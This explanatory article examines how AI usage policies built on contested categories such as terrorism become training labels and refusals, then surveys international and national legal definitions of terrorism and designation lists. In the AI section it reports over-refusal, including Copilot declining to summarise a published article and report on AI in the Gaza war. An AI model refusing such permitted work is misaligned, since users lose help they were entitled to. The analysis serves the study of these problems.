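# AI safety rules built on contested political categories: terrorism, extremism and hate, and the effect of changing the label

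## What is a category-based safety rule, and how does a model come to follow one?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish usage policies, which are rules on what people may use the models for. Some of these rules are category-based, meaning that they forbid help with a named class of wrongdoing, such as terrorism, violent extremism or hate. To apply such a rule, a person or a program has to decide whether a request or a person falls under the class. A conduct-based rule instead describes acts, such as planning to kill civilians, and applies to them whatever anyone calls them. Governments, courts and the people who label training data disagree about what terrorism, extremism and hate include, so a model's answer under a category-based rule may depend on which label is used as well as on what the user wants to do.

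A user might ask a chatbot with the rule "do not assist terrorism" to correct the English in a fundraising appeal for an armed group fighting a military government that took power in a coup. The group attacks barracks and army convoys but not civilians. One reviewer might classify the request as assisting terrorism, because a private group is using violence for political ends and the appeal funds it. Another might use the word only for attacks on civilians, call this an insurgency, and conclude that the rule does not apply.

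### Contested, not merely vague

The two reviewers agree about every fact, so more facts would not settle their dispute. The philosopher Gallie named such disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). People who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera understand both terms the same way and know what would decide the question, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may be disagreeing about the proper use of the term "work of art".

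On Gallie's account, people use an essentially contested concept to judge an achievement as valuable. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently without absurdity, and new circumstances can unpredictably change what counts as the achievement. People who use the concept know that others use it differently, and they defend their own use against theirs. Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary bowling championship that has no scoring system. Some teams bowl for speed and others for direction or spin, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best.

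Terms like "terrorism" are politically disputed as well as vague. A rule-writer who defines terrorism to exclude attacks on soldiers has taken a side in a political argument. "A large sum of money" is only vague, so a rule-writer can set it at $10,000 without requiring colleagues who preferred $8,000 to give up a principle.

*The Senses of Terrorism*, a philosophical paper, finds that the word terrorism "bears all the hallmarks" of Gallie's essentially contested concepts. Definitions usually include violence, civilian victims, a political aim, an intention to spread fear and a perpetrator outside the state. People weigh these elements differently, and the two reviewers disagree only about the victims. *Defining Terrorism* (Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić, 2026) analyses 470 definitions from academic, governmental and intergovernmental sources and reports that a universally accepted one "remains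 elusive".

"Terrorism" only partly fits Gallie's account of contested concepts. Gallie wrote about things people value, such as art and democracy, whereas "terrorism" is a term of condemnation. Gallie also set two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones: the rival users must all look back to a shared exemplar, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what that exemplar achieved. It is hard to say what rivalry over the word "terrorism" develops. But a policy writer can do without those two conditions. "Terrorism" is a contested category in the sense that competent, informed people dispute its boundary for political or moral reasons, and that is enough to cause trouble for a safety rule.

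"Extremism" is also contested, because it means distance from a political centre that differs between countries and changes over time. With "hate", people disagree about which groups deserve protection, whether the speaker's intention or the effect on the target counts, and when criticism of a religion becomes an attack on its believers.

"Synthesis of a nerve agent" is closer to "painted in oils". A chemist can establish whether a compound is sarin, and supporters and enemies of the government that holds it can accept the same test. Some cases are still hard, because some precursors have ordinary industrial uses and a toxicology lesson can gradually become instructions for synthesis. The difficulty in those cases is mostly deciding how much help counts as assistance. The terrorism rule has the same problem, and people also disagree about what "terrorism" means.

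### From policy text to behaviour

Philosophers can leave such a dispute open, but a deployed chatbot has to either correct the fundraising appeal or decline to, and a chain of earlier decisions determines which it does. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this chain to a legal system: people create rules, someone applies them to cases, and training enforces the result. Ambiguity enters when people write the rule and again when someone applies it, and training passes that ambiguity on to the model.

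The policy writer makes the first choice by using the word "terrorism" instead of describing acts, and then either defines the word or leaves it undefined. An undefined word can make a text easier to agree on because, as He and colleagues point out about statutes, each drafter can read a preferred meaning into it. But legislatures leave records that help courts interpret the text later, while the rule lists that AI developers use in training generally have no comparable records.

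Next the developer turns the policy into longer guidelines or a specification of how the model should behave. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, notes that specifications shape automated training and guide the human annotators who rate answers. Its tests of one specification exposed contradictions and ambiguities. At this stage the writer can decide whether attacks on soldiers count as terrorism, or can fail to notice the question. Sometimes the guidelines leave most of these decisions to the annotators. For an early dataset, Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what was harmful, as quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025).

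Annotators then produce labelled examples by marking a request or an answer as allowed or forbidden, or by picking the better of two answers. The fundraising appeal becomes a single data point, and the annotator's reason for the verdict is usually not kept.

Buyl and colleagues measured how much discretion annotators use when choosing between pairs of answers. They studied two public datasets of such choices, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and a safety dataset called PKU. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge, one principle at a time, which answer complied better. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs the principles conflicted, so choosing an answer meant ranking them. Where the principles did not conflict and at least one favoured an answer, annotators still chose the other answer in 28.9 per cent of cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4 per cent in the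 PKU data. Some of these mismatches may be GPT-4o's errors, since the study treated its judgements as correct, and the original annotators had not worked from those 21 principles. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that a label matches what the written rule requires.

The developer can use the examples to train the chatbot to refuse, to train a guard model, or both. A guard model is a separate program that sorts requests or answers into allowed and forbidden. In the most common form of refusal training, a reward model first learns from the annotators' choices to score answers, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models resembled the annotators, opposing the agreed principles in 21 to 23 per cent of cases in the Anthropic data. Chatbots did not come to match the annotators as readily. When the researchers asked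 a small model, Llama-3 8B, which of two answers it preferred, its choice went against the agreed principles in 66 per cent of cases before this training and 67 per cent after.

Models increasingly do the labelling as well. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a copy of the model criticises draft answers using a randomly chosen written principle, and a model also judges which of two answers follows a principle better. The judging model's interpretation of the category word therefore affects the training signal. A study by He and colleagues tested how far such judges agree. It rewrote 56 principles from Claude's constitution as plain rules and asked five open-weight models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about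 equality and protection against discrimination, this happened in more than 85 per cent of them.

To test whether the judges tend to read rules narrowly or broadly, the same researchers instructed each judge to read a rule both ways and kept the conversations in which the two instructions produced opposite verdicts. Without either instruction, all five judges on average favored the broad reading. Yet on a rule against "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm", most of them favored the narrow one. None of the rules He and colleagues single out mentions terrorism, and one dissenter in five is a lenient threshold for disagreement. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model interprets every rule in the same way.

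A user who is refused cannot see which step caused the refusal. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a published article and a think-tank report on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot declined and cited blocked content, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok supplied summaries. El Touny could not tell whether a policy, a filter or the model's training caused the refusal. This is one user's experience, so it does not show how often such refusals happen.

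### Systems that read the policy and systems that learned from examples

A traditional guard model learns from thousands of labelled cases and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers a boundary from what the forbidden examples have in common. If every armed group in those examples attacked civilians, the model cannot learn from them whether attacks on soldiers count. It will classify the fundraising appeal by whatever resemblance it has learned to detect, perhaps the name of a region or the word "fighters". To change the definition, a developer has to relabel examples and retrain the model.

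The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy and the content to classify, and produce a verdict together with the reasoning behind it. The developer can add a sentence about attacks on soldiers and see the effect at once. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. According to *LPG* (2026), which proposes a faster design, guard models that write out their reasoning run more than ten times slower. The guard must also find the clause that applies, which *RePolicy* (2026) treats as a separate skill to train. For a contested category, the choice of clause can decide the case. A guard that classifies the fundraising appeal as "political campaigning" may never check it against the terrorism rule.

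OpenAI trains its main reasoning models with a method that falls between these two designs. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching models the text of safety specifications and training them to reason about that text before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains how developers build the training data. A model receives a request together with the relevant policies and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer then deletes the policies, filters out poor examples and trains on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The finished model reasons about rules it has learned, without being given their text.

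Researchers are studying whether such background text changes what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before showing them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeated the experiment on six models, using a deliberately trivial preference for cream cheese. The documents tied this preference either to affordability or to America. The effects varied greatly between models. The documents shifted the models' attitudes directly, but there was only weak evidence that they changed what the models learned from the examples. A developer therefore cannot count on a well-written specification to determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

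### Three places where a label can act

A label is a word that places a person, group or act in a category. It can affect the outcome whether it appears in the rule, in a list of named groups, or in the user's request. A label in the rule sets the rule's scope. If the developer replaces "terrorism" with "attacks on civilians", the rule no longer covers the fundraising appeal, even though the appeal has not changed.

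Many governments formally designate certain groups as terrorist. If a rule relies on such a list, the outcome depends on whether the group is on it, regardless of what the group has done recently. The label can also come from the user's request. Users can call the same people "our resistance fighters", "the militants" or "a terrorist group", and the model usually cannot check which description is fair.

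To find out which label matters, a researcher changes one and keeps the others fixed. The system's design limits what this test can show. Every system processes the wording of the request, but a traditional classifier doesn't respond to a rewritten rule until someone retrains it. If the training text mostly pairs a group's name with "terrorist", a model can also treat that name as if it were on a list of terrorist groups, even when no such list exists.

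The basic experiment in this field is the label swap, which changes a word such as "militant" to "terrorist" and keeps the described act the same. A change in the model's answer is not always a fault, because a careful human reader might also take "terrorist" as a hint that civilians are in danger. That inference is weakest when the request already states who the targets are.

### Two errors and how to count them

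A safety rule can fail by letting harmful help through or by blocking harmless help, which is called over-refusal. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a stricter filter generally stops more of both kinds of request. When the category is contested, the two reviewers disagree about whether declining the fundraising appeal is correct or an over-refusal, so nobody can calculate an error rate for such cases without first choosing a definition. Label swaps partly avoid this problem because they test whether a model treats the same act alike under different labels, and nobody has to decide which treatment is right.

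The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it depends on what counts as declining. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) sort answers into complete refusals, partial refusals (the model objects but gives some help), full answers and failures such as nonsense. They divide complete refusals by the total of the first three groups. If a model gives 30 complete refusals, 20 partial refusals, 40 full answers and 10 nonsense answers, its refusal rate is 30 out of 90, or 33 per cent. Counting partial refusals as refusals would raise the rate to 56 per cent. Yadav and colleagues use GPT-4o to sort the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three judge models for about 86 per cent of one model's answers and 97 per cent of another's.

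Comparisons between two wordings use a few standard measures. In an invented example, a model refuses 40 of 200 requests that say "militant", or 20 per cent, and 70 of 200 comparable requests that say "terrorist", or 35 per cent.

- The percentage-point change is the plain difference between the rates, here 15 points. (In relative terms refusals rose by 75 per cent, a figure that sounds larger and describes the same result.)
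- The odds ratio compares refusals per non-refusal. The odds are 40 to 160, or 0.25, for "militant" and 70 to 130, or 0.54, for "terrorist", so the odds ratio is about 2.2. A value of 1 would mean no difference.
- The confidence interval expresses how far chance could have moved the result. A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. Here it runs from about 6 to 24 points for the difference, and from about 1.4 to 3.4 for the odds ratio. An interval that included 0 points, or an odds ratio of 1, would leave open the possibility that the label had no effect.

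An odds ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A ratio of 2 can correspond to a rise in refusals from 50 to 67 per cent, or from 1 to about 2 per cent. Averages can also miss changes that cancel out. If a new label turns ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals, the refusal rate stays the same. Some researchers therefore run every request in both wordings and report the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's classification changes.

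## Why has international law not agreed on a definition of terrorism?

Governments have been trying to define terrorism in international law since the 1930s. They agree that it mostly means killing, injuring or destroying in order to frighten a population or force a government to act, but they disagree about who should be exempt. Some governments want to exempt people who fight foreign occupation or colonial rule, and some want the definition to cover state soldiers. These two disputes have held up a general treaty for about 25 years.

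### From the League of Nations to the United Nations

King Alexander I of Yugoslavia and the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, died in an attack in Marseille in 1934. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, responded by preparing two treaties, one against terrorism and one to create an international criminal court. The League's *Draft Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of Terrorism* (1937) defined acts of terrorism as criminal acts "directed against a State". The version that governments signed that November described them as acts "intended or calculated to create a state of terror" in particular people, a group or the general public.

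Only violence against a state could be terrorism under this definition. The final *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of Terrorism* required governments not to encourage terrorist activities against other states, but the definition did not cover a government that terrorised its own population.

Twenty-four countries signed the treaty, which needed three ratifications to take effect. Only India ratified it, in January 1941, so it never took effect. The Wire's *Extradite or prosecute* attributes this failure to the signatories' inability to carry out their duty to hand over or try suspects, though the Second World War must also have played a part.

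The UN took up the subject in 1972, after the attack on Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics. The General Assembly gave its agenda item a 58-word title that covered both preventing terrorism and studying its causes in "misery, frustration, grievance and despair". In 1991 the Assembly shortened the title to "Measures to eliminate international terrorism" in resolution 46/51, which governments still cite when they want to separate terrorism from struggles against occupation.

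In December 1996 the UN General Assembly set up an Ad Hoc Committee, open to all member states, to draft treaties against terrorism. India proposed a comprehensive convention the same year. The committee began with narrower treaties and took up the comprehensive one in 2000.

### A definition without its exemptions

The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2013) contains the draft as it stood after thirteen years of negotiation. Under Article 2, a person commits an offence by unlawfully and intentionally causing any of three results:

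- death or serious bodily injury to any person;
- serious damage to public or private property, including government buildings, transport, infrastructure and the environment;
- damage to such property that causes, or is likely to cause, major economic loss.

The purpose of the conduct must also be to intimidate a population, or to compel a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting. A court may infer that purpose from the "nature or context" of the act, so a prosecutor does not need a manifesto or confession.

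There is little argument over this definition by itself. But it protects "any person", including soldiers, and all kinds of government buildings, so it would cover most rebellions and much ordinary warfare. The draft therefore depends heavily on Article 3, which excludes certain activities from the convention. The committee's main text omits Article 3, and the competing versions of it appear in an annex.

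The exemptions matter because the convention would oblige governments to act. If a fighter who bombed a barracks fled to a sympathetic neighbouring country, that country would have to extradite the fighter or submit the case to its own prosecutors. It could refuse extradition if it had substantial grounds to believe that the request was a pretext for punishing someone's political opinions, but not merely by calling the bombing a political offence. It would also have to deny refugee status to anyone seriously suspected of such an offence. If Article 3 exempted the bombing, the convention would impose none of these duties on the neighbour.

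Article 3 has three main versions. The coordinators, diplomats who led the talks on unresolved points, circulated one in 2002 and an expanded one in 2007. The Organisation of the Islamic Conference (now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, or OIC), a bloc of 57 states, proposed the other in 2002.

| | Coordinator, 2002 | Islamic Conference, 2002 | Coordinator, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt in armed conflict | Activities of "armed forces" that the law of armed conflict governs | Activities of "the parties" that the same law governs, including under foreign occupation | As in the coordinator's 2002 text |
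| Exempt state forces on official duty | Where other international rules govern their activities | Where their activities conform with international law | As in the coordinator's 2002 text |
| Added safeguards | None beyond a clause preserving prosecution under other laws | The same clause | Acts that match the definition remain punishable under other laws; the law of armed conflict is unaffected |
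| Main supporters | Most Western delegations | OIC members | Delegations that want to adopt it unchanged; OIC members will discuss it |

### Fighters against occupation

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, permits attacks on enemy soldiers and forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. All three versions leave some of the violence in armed conflicts to that law, but they differ on whose violence.

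OIC members prefer "the parties" because the phrase exempts everyone fighting in a conflict except mercenaries. In the 2013 talks, supporters of the phrase argued that it shifts attention from who acted to what they did. Defenders of "armed forces" replied that humanitarian law defines this term well, and that the definition includes non-state groups that meet certain conditions, whereas an undefined term might exempt more people than anyone intended. They added that "armed conflict" already covers foreign occupation, so the OIC's extra words about occupation are unnecessary.

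If these defenders are right, either wording would exempt an organised resistance army with a command structure. The choice matters more for irregular fighters, such as people who join an uprising without belonging to an organised force. It also matters politically, because a movement can cite the treaty phrase "including in situations of foreign occupation" as recognition of its situation, even if a court would reach the same result without it.

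India, which has long accused Pakistan of sponsoring attacks on its territory, opposes any such distinction. The New Indian Express' *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack* (2026) quotes the Indian delegate Biplab Kumar Deb rejecting a line between "good" and "bad" terrorism and reports him saying that nothing can justify targeting civilians. The OIC text does not justify it either, since it states that it makes no unlawful act lawful, and deliberately killing civilians in an occupied territory would remain a war crime. But such a killing might not be *terrorism* under the convention, in which case the convention's duties to extradite or prosecute would not apply. Both the name and the duties matter to a government whose citizens died in the attack.

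Negotiators have tried to accommodate supporters of self-determination without creating a broad exemption. One proposal would reaffirm peoples' right to self-determination in the preamble, and Argentina suggested adding a reference to the UN's 1960 declaration on decolonisation. The coordinator pointed out in 2013 that Article 3 already preserves the rights of "peoples", a word missing from the corresponding clause of the earlier treaty on terrorist bombings. Several delegations still wanted the definition itself to distinguish terrorism from legitimate struggle.

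### The armed forces of states

The dispute over state forces is about a few words in the exemption for their official duties. Suppose that soldiers in a country at peace fire on demonstrators to frighten others into staying at home. Human rights law governs the shooting and forbids it. Under the coordinator's wording, the convention would not apply, because other international rules *govern* what the soldiers did. The OIC's wording would deny them the exemption because the shooting was not *in conformity with* international law, so it could be treated as terrorism.

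Even the coordinator's version was ambiguous. It exempted state forces "inasmuch as" other rules govern them, and delegates discussed whether that meant "because" or "to the extent that". Under the second reading, an activity that no other rule governed would not be exempt.

Cuba and Nicaragua proposed addressing terrorist acts by states more directly. Cuba's amendment would make it an offence for someone in effective control of a state's troops to order or permit terrorist acts in breach of international law. Nicaragua's would cover people who control armed groups that answer to a state but are not part of its army. Supporters asked what use a "comprehensive" convention would be if it left out terrorist acts by states.

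Opponents answered that the convention is a criminal-law treaty for prosecuting individuals and that other laws, including the law on state responsibility, already cover military action. They also argued that soldiers exempt from one treaty can still be prosecuted under other laws. This is legally correct, since the 2007 text expressly preserves such prosecutions. It is less reassuring in practice, because the authorities best placed to prosecute the soldiers often belong to the government that sent them.

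Together the two disputes help explain why small differences in wording have been so hard to settle: each side can see the other's text as permitting its enemy's violence. In an occupied territory, the OIC text could exempt the resistance while exposing the occupying army's soldiers to prosecution as terrorists for unlawful acts outside combat. The coordinator's text would exempt the army more securely than irregular fighters.

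The negotiating method makes agreement harder. The committee worked on the basis that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", and many delegations wanted to adopt the treaty by consensus. In 2013, some pointed out that the General Assembly had just adopted the Arms Trade Treaty without consensus. The Assembly could adopt this treaty by vote too, but it could not make dissenting states join.

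### Where the negotiations stand

At its April 2013 session, the Ad Hoc Committee considered adopting the 2007 text, recording the state of the negotiations in a consolidated draft, or pausing. It decided it needed more time and recommended that the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, set up a working group. Such groups have continued the talks, usually meeting a couple of times each autumn.

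Peter Mohan Maithri Pieris of Sri Lanka, who chaired the 2024 working group, told the Sixth Committee that most delegations had repeated their earlier positions (*Oral report of the Chair of the Working Group*, 2024). Pieris also offered a definition of international terrorism "in light of" the UN Charter and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The 1977 protocol treats wars of self-determination against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes as international armed conflicts, so using it would bring the dispute over resistance movements into the definition.

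The working group met again on 17 October and 6 November 2025. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* reports that, in the wider debate that autumn, delegations again said that terrorism should be distinguished from struggles against foreign occupation. One view was that the brutalisation of occupied peoples was among the gravest forms of terrorism. On 21 November the committee adopted, without a vote, a resolution that recommended another working group for 2026.

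A related consensus broke down in the meantime. Since 2006 the General Assembly had approved every review of its Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, a non-binding plan, without a vote. The United States demanded a vote on the ninth review, and the Assembly adopted the text by 140 to 3 on 1 July 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* records that Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against. Their stated objections were mostly that the text was outdated or bloated, so the vote is not direct evidence of a new split over the definition. The resolution urged states to make every effort to conclude the convention.

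The dispute over state forces also came up in the debate around that vote, when delegates discussed the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's delegate described Russian attacks on the country's energy system as part of a campaign of terror against civilians. Russia's delegate replied that Russia struck only military and related industrial targets and that Ukraine was the one attacking civilians.

The Sixth Committee returned to the subject from 5 to 7 October 2026. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* page for that session lists the same task for the working group, "finalizing the process" on the convention. India again called for the convention's early adoption. It also wants a planned treaty on crimes against humanity to cover terrorism, according to IANS's *Terrorism should be considered crimes against humanity* (2026).

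### Agreement on particular acts

While talks on a general definition stalled, governments agreed on treaties about particular acts. The draft convention's preamble lists sixteen such instruments, including amendments and protocols, from a 1963 convention on offences aboard aircraft to 2005 agreements on nuclear terrorism and shipping. Others deal with hijacking, hostage-taking, attacks on diplomats and the marking of plastic explosives. Most of these treaties require governments to make the act a crime and to extradite or prosecute suspects.

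The 1970 hijacking convention shows how this approach avoids the argument over defining terrorism. A person commits the offence by unlawfully seizing or taking control of an aircraft in flight by force, threats or intimidation. A prosecutor does not have to prove a political motive or show that the hijacker is a terrorist.

The 1979 convention on hostage-taking includes a compromise over liberation movements. It does not apply to hostage-taking in armed conflicts, including wars against colonial domination and alien occupation, where the Geneva Conventions and their protocols already oblige a state to prosecute or hand over the hostage-taker. Those agreements also forbid hostage-taking, so the exemption does not allow liberation movements to take hostages. A similar compromise is harder to reach for a general definition of terrorism, because humanitarian law permits some of the acts that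 the definition would cover, such as killing soldiers.

The Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997 comes closer to a general rule. Its offence has four main elements:

1. The person acts unlawfully and intentionally.
2. The person delivers, places, discharges or detonates an explosive or other lethal device.
3. The target is a place of public use, a government facility, a public transport system or an infrastructure facility.
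4. The person intends to cause death or serious injury, or to cause extensive destruction that results in, or is likely to result in, major economic loss.

Despite its title, the 1997 Terrorist Bombings Convention does not require an intention to spread terror. Article 19 exempts armed forces in armed conflict and state forces on official duty. The coordinators later copied this wording into the draft comprehensive convention on terrorism. Governments had accepted it for bombings but could not agree to extend it to terrorism as a whole. Treaties on particular methods also leave gaps. The attacker who drove a truck through a crowd in Nice in 2016 used no explosive or other lethal device of the kind the convention covers.

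The Terrorist Financing Convention of 1999 comes closer to a general definition of terrorism than any other widely ratified treaty. It forbids people to provide or collect money for any offence in nine earlier treaties. A general clause also covers any other act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else "not taking an active part in the hostilities" in an armed conflict. The act's purpose must be to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation. This clause is narrower than the draft comprehensive convention because it omits damage to property and does not protect soldiers who are fighting.

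About 190 states have joined the financing treaty, but even this clause did not end the disagreement over what counts as terrorism. When they joined, Egypt, Jordan and Syria declared that they did not consider armed struggle against foreign occupation to be terrorism under the treaty. Other governments objected to these declarations as attempts to narrow the treaty.

The Security Council unanimously adopted another formula, Resolution 1566, in October 2004, a month after the siege of a school in Beslan, Russia. The resolution condemns "criminal acts, including against civilians" that meet three conditions. The perpetrators must intend to cause death or serious injury, or must take hostages. Their purpose must be to provoke terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation. The acts must already be offences under the existing treaties on terrorism. Under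 the resolution, no political, ideological or religious consideration can justify such acts.

Governments sometimes cite this passage as a definition, and India suggested in 2024 that it could serve as a basis for the comprehensive convention. But the last condition ties the passage to the earlier treaties, so it does not cover an attack that falls outside all of them because of its method or an exemption. The phrase "including against civilians" also leaves unclear how far the passage covers attacks on soldiers.

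### Does a definition already exist in customary law?

Some lawyers argue that the missing treaty matters less than it seems, because customary international law already defines terrorism. A customary rule binds states when they follow it because they regard it as law, even if no single document contains it.

In February 2011, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon concluded that a crime of terrorism had emerged in customary international law. The UN had set up the court to try those responsible for the 2005 bombing that killed Rafik Hariri, a former Lebanese prime minister. Its Appeals Chamber based the conclusion on a review of treaties, UN resolutions, national laws and court decisions. The crime has three elements: a criminal act, such as murder or arson, or the threat of one; an intention to spread fear among the population or to coerce a national or international authority; and a transnational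 element, such as perpetrators or victims from more than one country.

The tribunal applied Lebanese law to the defendants but used the international definition to interpret that law. Lebanese courts had tended to limit terrorism to acts using means that endanger the public by their nature, such as explosives. The tribunal's judges preferred a wider reading that could include a shooting.

In *Legislating from a Radical Hague* (2011), Ben Saul, a professor of international law at the University of Sydney, rejected the ruling, arguing that the judges had misread or exaggerated every kind of evidence they relied on. Almost every country has laws against terrorism, but they define it differently, and many deal with violence within one country instead of an international crime. The treaties on particular acts show that governments agreed to punish hijackers and bombers, but not that they accepted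 a general crime of terrorism.

Annual UN debates support Saul's view. At the July 2026 meeting on the strategy, Mexico's delegate complained of "legal vagueness and fragmentation" and called for an agreed definition. According to Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*, India's representative said that the lack of a universally agreed legal framework had hampered the fight against terrorism. Governments would have less reason to make these complaints if they believed customary law had already settled the definition. A defender of the tribunal could answer that these governments want a treaty mainly because it would require states to cooperate, and that they disagree about exemptions to a core definition they all accept.

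The tribunal confined its definition to peacetime and suggested only that a rule for armed conflict might be emerging. Even if the ruling is correct, it does not settle how to classify a resistance movement at war, the issue that has divided the Sixth Committee.

### One attack under several definitions

National legislatures could not wait for the UN to agree on a definition, so they wrote their own, and these differ. The UK's Terrorism Act 2000 covers the use or threat of serious violence, serious damage to property and several other kinds of dangerous action. The action must be intended both to influence a government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. If the attackers use firearms or explosives, a prosecutor need not prove the intent to influence or intimidate. "Government" includes foreign governments, whether democratic or not,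 and the Act contains no exemption for armed conflict.

The UK Supreme Court considered whether insurgent attacks on soldiers count as terrorism in *R v Gul* (2013). Mohammed Gul had posted videos online that included attacks on coalition soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. At his trial, the jury asked whether such attacks were terrorism, and the judge said they were. Gul was convicted of disseminating terrorist publications. He appealed, arguing that Parliament could not have meant the definition of terrorism to cover insurgents who attack soldiers in an armed conflict.

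The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal. It found no accepted international definition that could narrow the words of the Act, which plainly covered such attacks. But the judges noted that a definition this broad left prosecutors to decide which cases deserved a trial, and they thought it undesirable for Parliament to hand over that choice.

The United States has several statutory definitions of terrorism. One, in Title 22 of the US Code, is used for the State Department's annual terrorism reports and covers "premeditated, politically motivated violence" by subnational groups or clandestine agents against noncombatants. The department counts soldiers as noncombatants if they are not deployed in a war zone or a warlike setting. Another, in Title 18, is used in criminal prosecutions and civil lawsuits. It covers violent crimes that appear intended to intimidate a civilian population or to influence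 a government by intimidation or coercion, and it does not require the victims to be noncombatants.

Unlike the UK Act, Canada's Criminal Code exempts acts in an armed conflict that comply with the international law applicable to that conflict. It also exempts the official activities of state military forces to the extent that other rules of international law govern them.

The armed group from the earlier fundraising example can serve as a test. Suppose it has uniformed units under a central command and its fight against the military government has become an armed conflict. It plants a bomb in an army barracks in the war zone and kills fifteen soldiers. No civilians are present, and the attack breaks no rule of humanitarian law. The group announces it will continue until the generals resign. Everyone involved is a citizen of the same country.

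| Definition | Is the attack terrorism? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist Bombings Convention | No | It exempts armed forces in armed conflict and generally does not cover purely domestic attacks |
| General clause of the Financing Convention | No | The victims are soldiers in an ongoing conflict |
| Resolution 1566 | Probably not | The attack has to be an offence under an existing treaty |
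| Special Tribunal for Lebanon | No | Its definition is for peacetime and needs a transnational element |
| Draft convention, coordinator's exemptions | No, if the group counts as "armed forces" | Humanitarian law decides whether it does |
| Draft convention, OIC exemptions | No | The group is a party to the conflict |
| UK Terrorism Act 2000 | Yes | Explosives, a political cause and no exemption for armed conflict |
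| US Title 22 | No | Soldiers in a war zone are not noncombatants |
| US Title 18 | Yes, on its wording | The attack is a violent act intended to coerce a government |
| Canadian Criminal Code | No | The attack complies with the law of armed conflict |

These results concern only the word "terrorism". The military government could still prosecute the bombers for murder, because humanitarian law gives rebels in a civil war no immunity from ordinary criminal law. A separate provision of Title 18 also bars victims from suing over injuries from acts of war.

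The national definitions agree much more when there is no war. If a small political cell bombed the same barracks in a country at peace to bring down its government, the British, Canadian and both American definitions would cover the attack. The definitions differ over whether an armed conflict changes what an attack on soldiers should be called.

The results change again if the attackers are the government's own soldiers instead of rebels. If the army bombed a village to frighten its inhabitants, Title 22 would not ordinarily cover the attack, because an army is not a subnational group. Canada's exemption for state forces would probably apply even if the bombing was a war crime, because it depends on whether other international rules govern the attack, not on whether the army obeyed them. The UK Act has no express exemption for a foreign state's forces.

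On the original facts, someone who corrected the group's fundraising appeal would be helping to fund terrorism under the UK Act's definition, but not under the definition in Canada's code. That difference could disappear if Canada had listed the group by name, because a listing can make it a crime to support a group without a new inquiry into each attack.

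## Who decides which groups are called terrorist, and how stable are the lists?

Governments publish lists of terrorist groups even though they cannot agree on what terrorism is. Officials, banks and software companies can then check whether a group is listed instead of judging its attacks. Haspeslagh (2024), in *What happens to the ‘terrorists’?*, argues that because no agreed definition exists, "lists have come to define terrorism".

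Haspeslagh, who studies armed groups at King's College London, distinguishes calling a group terrorist from putting it on an official terrorist list. Colombia's government could stop calling the FARC rebels terrorists when it negotiated with them. Removing them from foreign lists took much longer. The FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016 and became a political party, but the EU kept the group on its list until 2017 and the United States until 2021.

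Haspeslagh's other example of permanence is weaker. Haspeslagh describes the Basque separatist group ETA, which disbanded in 2018, as still stuck on the international lists. But in May 2022 the State Department removed five groups believed defunct, including ETA, from its main list, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. removes five groups from terrorist blacklist but keeps Al Qaeda* (2022).

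British and American officials must still apply a statutory definition before they list a group. After that, anyone who relies on the list uses it in place of the definition, including an AI developer that writes "designated groups" into its usage policy.

### How a group gets on a list, and off it

The UN has no general list of terrorist groups. A committee of the Security Council's fifteen members lists people and groups associated with Al-Qaida or Islamic State, and another committee oversees sanctions on the Taliban. Neither committee lists Hamas or Hezbollah. The Al-Qaida committee decides by consensus, so one member can block a listing. An independent ombudsperson reviews requests for removal. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the entry is removed unless the committee agrees by consensus to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Council.

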